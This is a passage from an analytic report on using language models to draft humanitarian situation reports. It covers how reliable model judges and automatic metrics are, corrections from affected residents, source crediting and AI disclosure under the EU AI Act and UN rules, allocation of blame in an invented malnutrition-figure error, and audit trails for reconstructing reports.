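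In the peacebuilding study, the three models used as judges also scored the reports higher than the experts did. The UNDP staff gave the four groups of reports between 60% and 64% of the available points, while the models gave between 78% and 100%. GPT-4o gave full marks to its own reports. Bias towards its own work can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 2 had written none of the reports and still gave them 95% and 98%. The models also tended to take marks off on a different question from the ones where the experts did.

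These judges are all old now, and newer ones do better on some tasks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences as the standard, no model exceeded 0.51. Raw agreement on MT-Bench was about 85% for the best judges, so a developer could claim "85% agreement with humans" for a judge whose kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was no higher than 0.51.

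A model used as a judge can also be consistently wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated its verdict when Norman and colleagues asked again, but the order of the answers affected its choice. It favoured one position about 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if order had no effect. An office that asks a model to choose the better of two drafts should therefore ask again with the order reversed, and disregard the result if the model picks a different draft.

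Some studies support using model judges when the criteria are narrow. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared model judges with five experts on three defined criteria and found kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, about as high as the experts' agreement with one another. Broad comparisons of whole reports are harder to interpret. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when choosing between two research reports, while the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts had barely any shared standard for the judge to match. The test also used only ten pairs of reports.

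### Similarity scores and general ratings

Developers often test drafts with automatic metrics, which are formulas or small models that score a text without a human reader. One common metric, BERTScore, measures how closely a draft matches a reference text in meaning. Kumar compared BERTScore with his 15-category measure of completeness. On all three main disasters, drafts that scored higher on BERTScore tended to be less complete, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.47. Length explains part of this, since longer drafts covered more and scored lower. On Cyclone Idai, the correlation was still −0.25 after Kumar allowed for length. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, had no reliable relationship with completeness.

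The LT4CPR shared task, a 2026 research competition for automatic situation reports, ranks entries by the average of BERTScore and another similarity metric. Kumar did not test the second metric or the competition's reference reports, so he hasn't shown that the ranking is wrong. But a developer who optimised a tool for BERTScore could end up with one that leaves out more information.

Kumar also asked Gemini 3.7 Flash for a general rating of each draft's usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility. More complete drafts tended to get slightly higher ratings for Idai and lower ratings for Irma and Maria, but none of the three relationships was statistically significant after he corrected for the number of tests. Different models had scored completeness for Idai and for the two hurricanes, which complicates the comparison. However, the relationship for Idai stayed positive when a model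 from another family scored completeness, so the change of model probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. A high general rating is evidently a poor guide to whether a draft contains the information an office needs.

Because models had scored completeness too, Kumar labelled 100 items himself without seeing their verdicts. His plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but did not name the statistic. All four judges passed on raw agreement, which ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Only Gemini passed on kappa, with 0.80, while the others scored 0.59, 0.62 and 0.68. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement with him was 0.76 on professional reports but only 0.47 on machine-written ones, which are the texts an office would want it to check. Kumar was the only annotator and had approved the categories himself, so independent practitioners might agree with the judges less.

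Missing verdicts are also a problem. Qwen 3.8 Flash returned no usable verdict on the date and issuer for 28 of the 56 professional reports on Idai. A dashboard that leaves such cases out of its average will hide the fact that half the checks are missing. Software should send these cases to a person.

Accuracy scores depend on what the software compares the text with. Nemkova and colleagues used a tool that extracts claims and looks for evidence. One group of Llama 3 reports scored highest of the four groups (0.91) when the tool searched Google, but lowest (0.60) when it searched only the documents the system had collected. Some of that group's claims may have been true but come from the model's training instead of the collected documents, and a reviewer could not trace such claims. The researchers also ran a classifier for political bias, but it gave all four groups an average score of 0.99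 for being politically centrist, so its results can't help anyone choose between them.

### Checks that a model can take over

A judge that misses most bad answers can still help reviewers by flagging some of them. In the ISI calculation, about three quarters of the answers the judge rejected were irrelevant, but so were about 30% of the answers it approved. An office can therefore add claims to the reviewer's list when a model rejects them, but shouldn't remove any because the model approves them.

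A model is best used for narrow checks that need only the text it is given. It can look for a figure without a date, a sentence that repeats an earlier one, a phone number, or two sections that give different totals for the same district. It can also compare a claim with the cited passage and flag where the claim omits a place or uses a stronger verb. It can sort the log of corrections into types, provided someone checks a sample. Ordinary software is better for adding up figures.

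People need to keep making the decisions that depend on values or on information outside the draft, such as whether a source is propaganda or whether naming an armed group would endanger staff. Using a second model from another company may reduce some shared errors, but in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that models used as judges can have the same failings as the models they evaluate.

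An office should test each delegated check separately, because an average can hide a weak one. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on replies to people showing signs of psychosis and found that kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the criterion and the model. To test a citation check, two analysts could label 200 claims independently and then settle their differences. If 18% of the claims are unsupported, the model should catch 36. If it catches 29 of them, or 81%, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. That is precise enough to use the model as an extra alarm, but not to replace the reviewer. Smaller tests provide little information. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested its judges with 30 documents and one expert, and its confidence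 intervals were too wide for the agreement scores to be reliable. The office also has to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, which can happen without notice.

### Corrections from people in the emergency

The experts on the ISI and UNDP panels know what international agencies want from a report, so they can judge whether it is useful and well organised. But a nurse in a camp knows more about whether people there have cholera. Offices should therefore choose experts according to what needs checking. A health specialist can say whether a number of cases is alarming, someone who reads the source's language can check a translation, and residents can say whether a road is open.

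Mahanta and Johnson write that GANNET's analysts and technical team often review output with local and national responders before publication. This is the most direct evidence of local correction in any of these systems, but Mahanta and Johnson don't say who takes part, whether those people are paid or whether they can stop a report. They also describe no way for residents to dispute one. None of the evaluations above mentions asking people who lived through an emergency to judge a report about it. The method proposed below is therefore untested.

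Before clearing a report, the office could take the three or four claims that matter most for a district, translate them and read them over the phone to someone there. Sending a village committee a long report in English and inviting comments is unlikely to produce many corrections. Specific questions, such as "Which villages have had no visit from any agency?", work better on the call than a request for feedback. The person can also mention a problem that the draft leaves out.

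After publication, residents need a phone number or voice-message service in their own language, and a named person who has to answer by a set date. Suppose the report puts the number of people displaced by floods at 48,000, and the local relief committee objects. If the figure in the source is 4,800, the named person can correct it the same day and send the correction to everyone who received the report. If the committee also disputes the 4,800 because its volunteers counted 7,000, the office should ask about the dates, the area and the method before replacing 4,800 with 7,000. If the difference remains, it should publish both counts with their issuers.

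Local knowledge needs checking like any other source. A committee may expect a higher count to bring more aid, just as a government may prefer a lower one, and the committee's members may not represent women, minorities or recent arrivals. Disputing a figure can also be dangerous if the authorities issued it. The office should store the objector's name separately from the correction and keep the objector's message out of the tool's document collection, where the model could quote it in a later report.

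These corrections belong in the same log as the reviewers' own. Several objections from one district may reveal a bad source or a boundary the software drew in the wrong place. If a district never sends any, its residents may be satisfied with the reports or may never have heard of them. The office can call a few residents to find out.

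## Crediting sources and assigning responsibility

A resident who wants to dispute a figure needs to know which organisation did the count, which one published the figure and whether anyone checked it. Drafting software can make this harder to find out. A single sentence may combine a ministry's count, information from a charity's bulletin and wording generated by the software, in a report published by an agency that did none of the counting.

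### What to credit and disclose

The credit for a figure belongs to the organisation that produced it and includes the date of the count. In the report on Northern District, the district authority produced the figure and the charity only repeated it. A full credit would read "district authority, 2 March, cited in a charity's bulletin of 4 March". Readers then know whom to ask and won't mistake two bulletins repeating one count for two separate counts. If naming a source would endanger someone, the report can credit "a health worker in the district, name withheld for safety", and the office can keep the name elsewhere.

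The report also has to name the office that issues it, because a reader in the district can't tell from the name of a worldwide organisation which office could correct the report. If several agencies publish a report together, they should name the one that is accountable for it.

Disclosing the model's part takes more than the phrase "AI-assisted". An analyst who wrote a report herself and used a model to fix the spelling could use that phrase, and so could an office that published a model's draft unread. A useful disclosure describes which steps the model carried out and what people checked afterwards. The law firm PLMJ lists technical details that the EU's voluntary code on AI-generated content encourages providers to attach where feasible, including the name of the system and its provider, the time of creation, the version of the model and the type of operation. Those details help an investigator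 identify the software, but they don't help a reader decide how far to trust a figure. For a report of 190 claims, an office could write:

"On 16 March, a language model (name and version) drafted this report from 96 documents, listed on the last page. It chose the topics and wrote the summary. Our analysts checked every figure and every statement about outbreaks, road access and gaps in aid against the sources. They also checked 20 of the other 130 claims. The head of office approved the report. Please send corrections to the address below."

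The admission that some claims went unchecked is probably the most useful part for readers, though many offices would hesitate to make it. An office unwilling to print it can check more claims or publish fewer. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is no substitute, because it leaves the checking to readers, who usually have less time and fewer sources than the office.

### The EU's labelling rule

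Of the rules discussed here, only the EU's AI Act carries fines. Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. If they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, they must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A recent amendment gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it did not postpone deployers' duty to disclose.

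On 20 July, the European Commission (2026) issued non-binding guidelines on the article. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines' sections on published text don't discuss situation reports, but their definitions seem to cover a report on ReliefWeb, since anyone can read it and it deals with matters such as public health and security. A report that stays inside an organisation does not count as published.

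Under the guidelines, the organisation is the deployer, and employees who follow its instructions are not separate deployers. An agency that decides to use a drafting tool therefore has the duty even if it has no technical control over the software. A client that commissions work without deciding whether or how the contractor uses AI is not a deployer. By that reasoning, if a charity buys a finished weekly report, the duty would probably stay with the company that produced it. ReliefWeb would not be the deployer for reports that others post there, although the Commission encourages hosts to preserve labels.

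Publishers outside the EU are covered if they foresee that people in the EU will receive and use the text. A charity in Nairobi that posts its reports online for readers including European donors would probably be covered.

The exception for human review applies only if someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text, which includes fact-checking as a minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" do not qualify. In an example from the European Commission, an official approves an AI-generated public safety warning before distribution, and the warning needs no label. But a director who receives a draft without its sources ten minutes before the deadline could hardly claim to have examined its substance. It is less clear whether an office that checks every figure and a sample of the other claims would qualify, because the guidelines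 don't say how much of a text the reviewer has to fact-check.

The exception also stops applying if AI makes substantive changes after sign-off. An office that clears a report and then has a model write a new executive summary would have to review the summary or label it. It is less clear whether machine translation counts as a substantive change. The guidelines treat it as a minor alteration in the context of providers' marks, but the translated article they use as an example of text that needs no label had been reviewed by a person. An office that translates a cleared report by machine should therefore have someone check the translation.

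The exception makes sense for newspapers because an editor is already legally responsible for every article. It works less well for situation reports, because a reader who sees no label can't tell whether people wrote the text or a model wrote it and somebody reviewed it. The publisher is also the first to judge whether its own review was good enough. OCHA's data centre followed the better practice in HDX Signals by labelling the summaries as AI-generated even though a person reviewed them.

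Failing to label AI-generated text when Article 50(4) requires it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. However, an office that labelled its text would comply with Article 50(4) even if a figure in it were wrong by a factor of ten.

Organisations can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. Signatories commit to having policies for human review before publication and to making someone editorially responsible (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. An agency that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies.

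### UN, ICRC and voluntary standards

The UN's chief technology officer sent out the *Updated UN Guidance on the Use of AI Tools at Work* in March 2025. It applies to UN Secretariat staff, including those at OCHA. They must verify AI output "very carefully" and remain accountable for its quality, accuracy and appropriateness. The steps the guidance lists for staff do not include telling readers that a model wrote the text.

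The UN guidance mainly concerns Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, where the person who types the request also reads the answer. It makes the "user or content creator" responsible for verification. In a drafting pipeline, one team chooses the settings, an analyst reviews the draft and an official approves it, so any of them might be the user. The guidance could leave the duty with whichever employee generated the draft. EU law avoids this difficulty by placing the duty on the organisation.

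Other UN rules are broader or cover different material. In 2022 the heads of UN organisations endorsed the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The ten principles include transparency, human oversight and accountability, but each organisation still has to turn them into procedures. WHO's *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025) applies to all its staff and contractors. Peacekeeping staff have a more specific procedure, the UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026), which applies to everyone who produces, approves or distributes such content. A mission could therefore have detailed rules for the AI-generated images in its reports but not for the AI-generated text.

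The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in armed conflicts, adopted an AI policy in 2024, and its Digital Governance Board oversees compliance. In *Trying to square the circle*, ICRC adviser Devidal (2024) describes the policy as aspirational. He writes that humanitarian organisations should at least explain when, why and how they use AI, and that an organisation unable to do so should probably not use it. Organisations also need working procedures for complaints and remedies.

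Devidal also distinguishes low-risk administrative uses from uses that affect aid programmes. Officials send supplies based on situation reports, so an organisation that makes this distinction should treat drafting them as a use that affects aid, even though it looks like administrative work.

The Core Humanitarian Standard, which aid organisations first agreed in 2014 and revised in 2024, sets out nine commitments to people in crises. Several apply to an inaccurate report, though none is specifically about AI. People should be able to raise complaints safely and have them addressed, receive aid that does no harm, and expect organisations to manage resources responsibly. The standard is voluntary. Organisations that adopt it can have outside auditors verify their work, and donors can require this for funding. But someone harmed by a false figure can't claim compensation under the standard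 alone.

### UN immunity

The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from "every form of legal process" unless it waives its immunity. It also protects UN officials from legal process over what they write in the course of their work. A family that lost food aid because of a mistake in an OCHA report therefore normally could not sue OCHA or the official who approved the report. The convention requires the UN to provide another way to settle private-law disputes, such as claims for injury, but the UN has considerable power to decide which claims qualify.

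After evidence linked Haiti's cholera epidemic to UN peacekeepers, victims sought compensation. The UN rejected their claims in 2013, saying they would involve a review of political and policy matters, and a US appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The Secretary-General apologised later that year and proposed a programme of support, but donors provided only a small part of the money. A person harmed by an incorrect situation report would have a much weaker case, because it is harder to prove that a published figure left a child untreated than to prove the source of an epidemic.

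The AI Act exempts international organisations when they cooperate with the EU on law enforcement or justice, which suggests that it could cover their other uses of AI. But immunity would also be an obstacle to enforcing the Act, because a UN agency would claim it if an authority tried to impose a fine.

Outsiders can still ask the issuing office for a correction and take the matter to the country's Humanitarian Coordinator. They can report suspected misconduct or mismanagement to the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services. Donor governments can raise the matter with the agency or in its governing body. None of these routes guarantees the complainant a decision or compensation. UN staff have better protection because they can challenge discipline over a report before the UN Dispute Tribunal.

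Charities generally lack this immunity, so people can sue them or complain to national regulators. But a claimant would usually have to show that the charity owed her a duty of care and that its figure caused her loss.

### Duties along the chain

Many of these rules apply to the organisation that uses the model, but other parties can also cause or prevent errors. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new code of practice means* (2026) calls working out who is responsible one of the hardest parts of following the EU code, because model providers, hosts, integrators and deployers may all be involved. A humanitarian report also involves organisations that supply the figures and officials who act on them. No existing rule divides duties among all these parties, so the division below is a proposal. It gives each party duties over what it can control.

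The organisation that produces a figure should print the country, date and definition close to it, so they are more likely to stay together when software splits the document. If the organisation later revises the figure, it should announce the change instead of only replacing the file.

The tool's developer is responsible for how the software collects, labels and retrieves documents, because customers usually can't inspect those steps. The developer should test them and warn every customer when one finds a fault. The company that supplies the language model has less control over any particular report, but it should describe the model's known weaknesses and give notice before changing the model. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2026) warns that technology can bring in new actors who are not bound by humanitarian principles. An agency therefore has to put these duties into its contracts.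 A small agency has little influence over a large model provider, so it may have to negotiate through the developer.

The reviewer must make the checks she has time for, starting with the most important, and record truthfully which ones she skipped. The clearing officer must read that record and decide whether the report is fit to publish. Only the agency's management can give them enough time, choose another tool or stop using the current one. Management is also accountable to everyone outside the agency.

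Officials who use the report to send money or supplies also have a duty to check it. They can't repeat the whole review, but they can call the issuing office about a figure that would change a large decision, particularly if the figure has risen sharply since the last report.

### A wrong figure and its consequences

In the following invented case, an error like GANNET's mix-up over the Cameroon report gets through and affects supplies.

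An office in Country A uses a drafting tool bought from a developer. The tool's software mislabels an aid appeal for distant Country C as one for Country A. The draft then states that 250,000 children in Country A need treatment for severe malnutrition. It cites Country A's own appeal, which gives the number as 50,000. Last month's report gave 48,000.

The reviewer has 40 minutes. As the office instructs, she checks a random sample, 20 of the 190 claims, which gives her about an 11% chance of picking this one. She notes on the clearance form that she has not checked the other 170. The clearing officer reads the note and signs anyway, because donors are meeting the next morning.

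A supply official at a regional warehouse has 120,000 cartons of therapeutic food, each enough to treat about one child. He divides them between Country A and its neighbour, Country B, in proportion to need. Country B has 150,000 children who need treatment.

With the correct figure, Country A has a quarter of the children and would receive 30,000 cartons, leaving 90,000 for Country B. The wrong figure makes Country A appear to have 250,000 of 400,000 children, or 62.5%, so it receives 75,000 cartons and Country B receives 45,000. Country A can then treat all 50,000 of its children, 20,000 more than it otherwise could, and has 25,000 cartons left over. Country B can treat 45,000 fewer children.

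The table also shows that the developer had already corrected similar labels for two other customers without warning this office, and that the agency's management had recently cut review time from half a day to 40 minutes.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed | What it owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation that issued both appeals | Nothing about the mix-up | Little, beyond printing the country's name beside each figure | Confirmation of the right figure the same day |
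| Tool developer | Two other customers had found wrong labels | It could have checked every label and warned its customers | A search for other reports that used the mislabelled document, and a repair |
| Model provider | Models can repeat a wrong passage, but nothing about this one | Very little, if the passage did not name the country | Information about the model, if investigators need it |
| Reviewer | She had not checked 170 claims | She could have asked to check the headline figures first, but could not move the deadline | A truthful account of her checks |
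| Clearing officer | Most claims were unchecked | He could have delayed the report or removed the unchecked figures | An explanation of why he signed |
| Publishing agency | It had cut the time for review without testing the effect | It could have allowed more time, changed the instructions or stopped using the tool | A public correction, help for those affected and a change to the procedure |
| Supply official | The figure had risen fivefold in a month | He could have telephoned before dividing the stock | A new allocation, and an explanation to clinics in Country B |

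Some of these answers depend on details. If the passage had named Country C and the model had failed to use it, the model provider would have more to explain. If the reviewer had been given six hours and spent most of them on formatting, she would bear much more of the blame.

### Who should bear the blame

Mahanta and Johnson place responsibility for harm on the people who make the final decision. According to a report published by Tsinghua University's CISS, participants at a 2026 humanitarian symposium in Beijing took a similar view, agreeing that nobody can shift legal and ethical responsibility to machines. The advantage of this position is that the agency in Country A can't excuse itself by blaming the software.

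It is hard to decide which human judgement counts. The reviewer judged only 20 claims, the clearing officer decided to publish, and the supply official decided where the cartons went. The position is fairly convincing for the clearing officer, who knew the review was incomplete and could have waited. It is much less convincing for the reviewer, who had no say over publication. It can also draw attention away from the developer, whose software introduced the error and who had seen the same fault before. Mahanta and Johnson recognise part of this problem when they warn against authority without competence, but their conclusion still suits a developer like Data Friendly Space, at least where another organisation's staff make the final decision.

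People like the reviewer risk becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish drew on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public attention focused on the operators even though the design of the systems had also contributed.

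The reviewer in Country A fits this description closely. Her name is on the form, and an investigator could easily point to the citation she didn't open. But with the time and instructions she had, she was about nine times as likely to miss the figure as to check it. The clearing officer might claim that he was in a crumple zone too, since the donors' meeting put him under pressure. His claim is weaker because he could have removed the unchecked figures and still published on time. Elish's idea shows when people have blamed the wrong person, but it doesn't determine who should take the blame instead.

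In 1980, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described a more general version of this difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. In Country A, a correct label, a longer review, a refusal to sign or a phone call from the warehouse would each have prevented the harm, so every party can truthfully point to another that could have stopped it.

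Thompson argued that individual officials can still be to blame, depending on what each contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. He rejected the views that responsibility automatically falls on the person at the top or belongs only to the group. His later work puts more weight on making particular people responsible for designing institutions that prevent the next failure. Under his original test, the clearing officer cannot claim ignorance as an excuse, and the developer has only a weak claim to it because it knew about the earlier labels. Under the later approach, the agency's managers bear the most responsibility because they designed a review that was likely to miss the error.

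This approach explains the case best, but it is slow and complicated for anyone outside the organisation. A clinic in Country B can't investigate seven parties in three countries before asking for help. The publishing agency should therefore accept responsibility to outsiders for the whole report, whatever caused the error, and divide the blame internally afterwards. It can recover costs from the developer if the contract allows. The reviewer should answer only for what she could have done with the time and authority she had. This also encourages her to report unchecked claims honestly, which she may stop doing if the form is used as evidence against her.

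The objection to this arrangement is that organisations can hide behind collective responsibility. An agency might apologise, promise to learn lessons and leave the same managers to set the same deadline. To prevent this, the agency should state publicly which procedure it will change, by what date, and the title of the official responsible.

### Correcting the report

The first step in Country A is to telephone the supply official, before anyone writes a correction. He can change the allocation in minutes if the cartons are still in the warehouse, but moving them could take weeks if they have reached clinics. The agency should let the named contact telephone him without full clearance. Until staff know the correct figure, the contact can tell people to stop using the old one.

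The published correction should stand at the top of the report and give both figures. For example:

"Correction, 19 March: We originally reported that 250,000 children in Country A needed treatment for severe malnutrition. The correct figure is 50,000. Our drafting software took the higher figure from a document about Country C, and we did not check it before publication. Anyone who used the incorrect figure to allocate supplies should contact this office today."

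Quietly replacing the file would leave readers with two versions and no way to tell which is right, and would hide the error from people who had already acted on it. The agency should keep the original available to investigators. If the original contains personal data or puts someone in danger, the agency should tightly restrict access to it.

A correction on a website reaches only people who return to it. The office should send the notice to everyone who received the report and ask ReliefWeb and other sites to replace or mark their copies. It also needs to search for later reports that repeat the figure. Translations, summaries and any copies in the document collections of other agencies' drafting tools need the same correction. The developer has to look for other figures from the mislabelled document, because one wrong label may have affected several reports.

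Some people who relied on the figure may never identify themselves. The agency can start with those most likely to have used it, such as donors at the meeting, the nutrition coordinators and the managers of nearby warehouses. It should ask each of them to confirm that they have seen the correction and to say whether they acted on the earlier figure. If anyone did, the agency will need to do more than correct the report.

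### Answering to people who never saw the report

The families who lost out live in Country B, but the report was about Country A. A complaints line printed in the report would probably never reach them, even if it were in their own language. They would see only that a clinic had run out of therapeutic food, and have no reason to connect this with a report about another country. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, ask who can say "no" to AI that organisations use in the name of people in crises. These families could not have refused it, because nobody had told them about it.

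The agency therefore has to begin the process itself. It should ask the organisations that run nutrition programmes in Country B to explain the shortage to clinics and community representatives, and to say when more cartons will arrive. The explanation need only say that an aid agency published a wrong number and that food that should have gone to Country B went elsewhere. People also need a way to reply, because they may know of children the clinics turned away. Staff can then look for those children and treat the most urgent cases first.

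Redress is harder than correction because nobody can identify everyone who lost treatment. Even with the right allocation, Country B would have received 90,000 cartons for 150,000 children, leaving 60,000 without treatment. With the wrong allocation, 105,000 went without. No record could show which 45,000 of them would otherwise have received a carton, so payments to individual families would exclude many people who were harmed or include many who were not. The agency and the supply official could instead send the 25,000 unused cartons to Country B, pay for transport and seek emergency funds for another 20,000. Where a clinic's records show that it sent a child away because of the shortage, the agency should also offer that family follow-up care and compensation if the child came to serious harm.

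## Keeping records that let an auditor reconstruct a report

The Country A example included every fact needed to divide the blame, such as which document had the wrong label and what the clearing officer read before he signed. A real investigator starts with the published report and whatever records the office kept. She needs an audit trail, which is a stored record that lets an outsider reconstruct how an office made, changed and approved a report.

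An outsider can test an audit trail by picking any claim in a report months after publication. From the stored records alone, she should be able to find the source as it read at the time, the model's original wording, every change a person made and the approval.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions, such as the choice of data and settings, to the people who own and approve them. To find both where a wrong figure came from and who let it through, an auditor would need more than a list of model calls without names or a signed clearance form.

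### What to store at each stage

An auditor needs a log of what a drafting tool did, even if there is a description of how it should work. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, points out that such a description records what somebody intended rather than what happened, because later changes to prompts or retrieval can make it out of date. Kumar ran into a similar problem in his study of machine-written situation reports. His program set a maximum length for the output of DeepSeek's models but used the wrong name for the setting, so DeepSeek's service ignored it, and 75% of 3,532 calls exceeded the limit. An auditor who read only the settings would have thought the limit applied. The log therefore has to include what the model returned as well as what the software requested.

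Logs also make it possible to correct mistakes in a published account. Kumar's results files named the wrong model as the judge of general quality, but his request logs showed that the judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash. Decostanzi and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Flash as the ISI system's question filter in most of their paper, but GPT-4o in one passage about testing it. Their published code may show which model the program calls, but only a log made during the study would show which model filtered the questions.

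According to *LAAF*, there is no standard format for recording the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and settings behind each output, so an office has to specify the fields itself, and put them in the contract if it buys the tool. The table below is one proposal. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash, so an auditor can recalculate it to check that nobody has altered a stored copy.

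| Stage | What to store | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source collection | A copy of each file with its hash, issuer, web address and retrieval date, and a list of excluded documents with reasons | What the source contained that day, and what the office left out |
| Model calls | Model name and version, time, full prompt, settings and retrieved passages | What the model received |
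| Unedited draft | The model's exact text, with its first citations and any replacements | Whether the model or a person introduced the wording |
| Review | Each edit with its author, time and reason, and the claims the reviewer checked or skipped | Who changed a claim, and whether anyone recorded checking it |
| Clearance | The approver's name and role, the time, and the hash of the approved version | Whether the office published the text that the officer approved |
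| After publication | Complaints, revised sources, corrections and the people who received them | When the office could have known about a problem, and what it did |

Offices are probably most likely to forget to record the documents they excluded. Kumar's list of 125 professional reports accounts for three exact duplicates and a report on the Puebla earthquake that dropped out because its converted file's name began with an underscore, which the program reserved for other purposes. In a relief office, a file lost this way could be the only bulletin on a cholera outbreak. Without a list of exclusions, an auditor couldn't tell whether the bulletin was lost by accident or never collected.

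The office also has to protect the log from later changes. The design in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* uses append-only storage, which lets software add entries but not alter old ones. A common way to reveal changes is to include each entry's hash in the next entry, so that altering an old entry creates a mismatch. An administrator with full control could still rebuild the log from the altered entry onwards. If the office sends the latest hash to an outside body every week, the rebuilt log won't match the hash held there.

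### Links and repeat runs

A link shows what a page contains today, which may differ from what the software collected. Situation reports in OCHA's former online format could change in this way. *Form Fields*, OCHA's instructions for the format, told offices to change a report's date whenever they made a substantial update. Someone who had cited a report in May could therefore find July's figures at the same address.

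Copyright makes keeping copies harder. Decostanzi and colleagues could publish their code, prompts and finished reports, but licensing restrictions prevented them from publishing the source documents, so they provided links. An office may be able to keep private copies of such documents, but it should settle this with its suppliers, along with an auditor's right to read them. It should keep both the original file and the text the model received, because the two can differ. The ISI system, for example, removes bullet points and web addresses and replaces some characters after splitting documents into passages.

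An auditor needs the original draft because running the model again may not reproduce it. A language model usually chooses each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different wording or a different figure. The ISI system's questions vary in the same way, so a second run could produce a report that doesn't contain the disputed claim.

The provider may also have replaced the model. Kumar used two DeepSeek models on 30 and 31 August 2026 under public names that DeepSeek can point to a newer version at any time. DeepSeek offered no fixed identifier for the versions he used, but he learned from its list of updates that one dated from 13 August and the other from 31 July. He recorded the time of each call and a hash of each output, and did not promise that a new run would match.

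Decostanzi and colleagues identify one of their models only as GPT-4o "as of February 2025". An office should choose a model with a fixed version identifier if it can, and should always record the time of each call to the model. Rerunning the stored prompt and passages can help show whether an error is likely to recur. If the same mistake appears in 15 of 20 new drafts, the developer has a fault to fix. But these runs test only the current system, so the auditor still needs the original draft to know what the model wrote for the report.

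### Auditing one displacement figure

The corrected report on Northern District attributed a count of 62,000 displaced people to the district authority and dated it 2 March. Suppose that in September a donor's auditor follows the citation to the charity's bulletin and finds 51,000. She wants to know whether the office exaggerated the number. The relevant part of the log looks like this:

| Entry | Date and time | Record |
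|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 March, 06:10 | Software downloads the charity's bulletin and stores a copy (hash begins 9c41) |
| 2 | 16 March, 09:02 | Software sends the model a prompt and ten passages, which the log identifies by their position in the stored files; the log gives the model version and settings |
| 3 | 16 March, 09:03 | Model returns "In Northern District, 62,000 people are displaced", citing the bulletin |
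| 4 | 16 March, 11:40 | Reviewer enters a new passage that names the authority, dates its count and adds a newer count from shelters; reason: "Old count shown as current. Authority has no newer total, by phone." |
| 5 | 16 March, 16:25 | Clearing officer approves the report (hash begins e07b) |
| 6 | 16 March, 16:40 | Office publishes the report (hash begins e07b) |
| 7 | 23 March, 06:10 | Software downloads the bulletin again from the same address (hash begins 51fa) |

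The auditor works backwards from the published sentence:

1. She calculates the hash of the published report. It matches entries 5 and 6, so nobody changed the text after the clearing officer approved it.
2. Entry 4 shows that the reviewer added the issuer and date. Comparing it with entry 3 shows that the number 62,000 was already in the model's draft.
3. Entry 2 leads to a passage in the stored bulletin that gives 62,000, so the model did not invent the figure.
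4. The hash of the stored bulletin matches entry 1. The office's copy is the file that the software downloaded on 15 March.
5. She calls the charity, which explains that the authority later found 11,000 double registrations. The charity replaced the bulletin on 20 March, four days after the office published its report.

The office therefore reported its source correctly. But entry 7 shows that its software had the revised bulletin, with the new figure, by 23 March, and the log contains no correction in the almost six months after that. The auditor recommends that the software alert the named contact whenever the hash of a cited source changes.

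Suppose the office had not stored the bulletin or the unedited draft. Without the bulletin, the auditor can't tell from the office's records whether the source changed or the office got the number wrong. Entry 2 doesn't help, because it identifies passages only by their position in the missing file. If the charity still has its old version, she can compare its hash with the one in entry 1. If it doesn't, she has to take the charity's word for what the bulletin contained.

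Entry 4 contains only the new passage, so without the unedited draft the auditor can't tell whether the model or the reviewer introduced the figure. The linked source gives 51,000, but the report gives 62,000. Only the reviewer's name appears beside that number, and although she did her job well, she can't prove it.

### What citations, explanations and logs can prove

A citation lets a reader check whether a passage supports a claim, but it doesn't prove that the model took the claim from that passage. The ISI system may replace citations after writing an answer. It later renumbers the citations across the report and merges duplicates, so citation 12 in the published report may have been citation 3 in the original answer. An auditor needs both numbers and any citation the system replaced.

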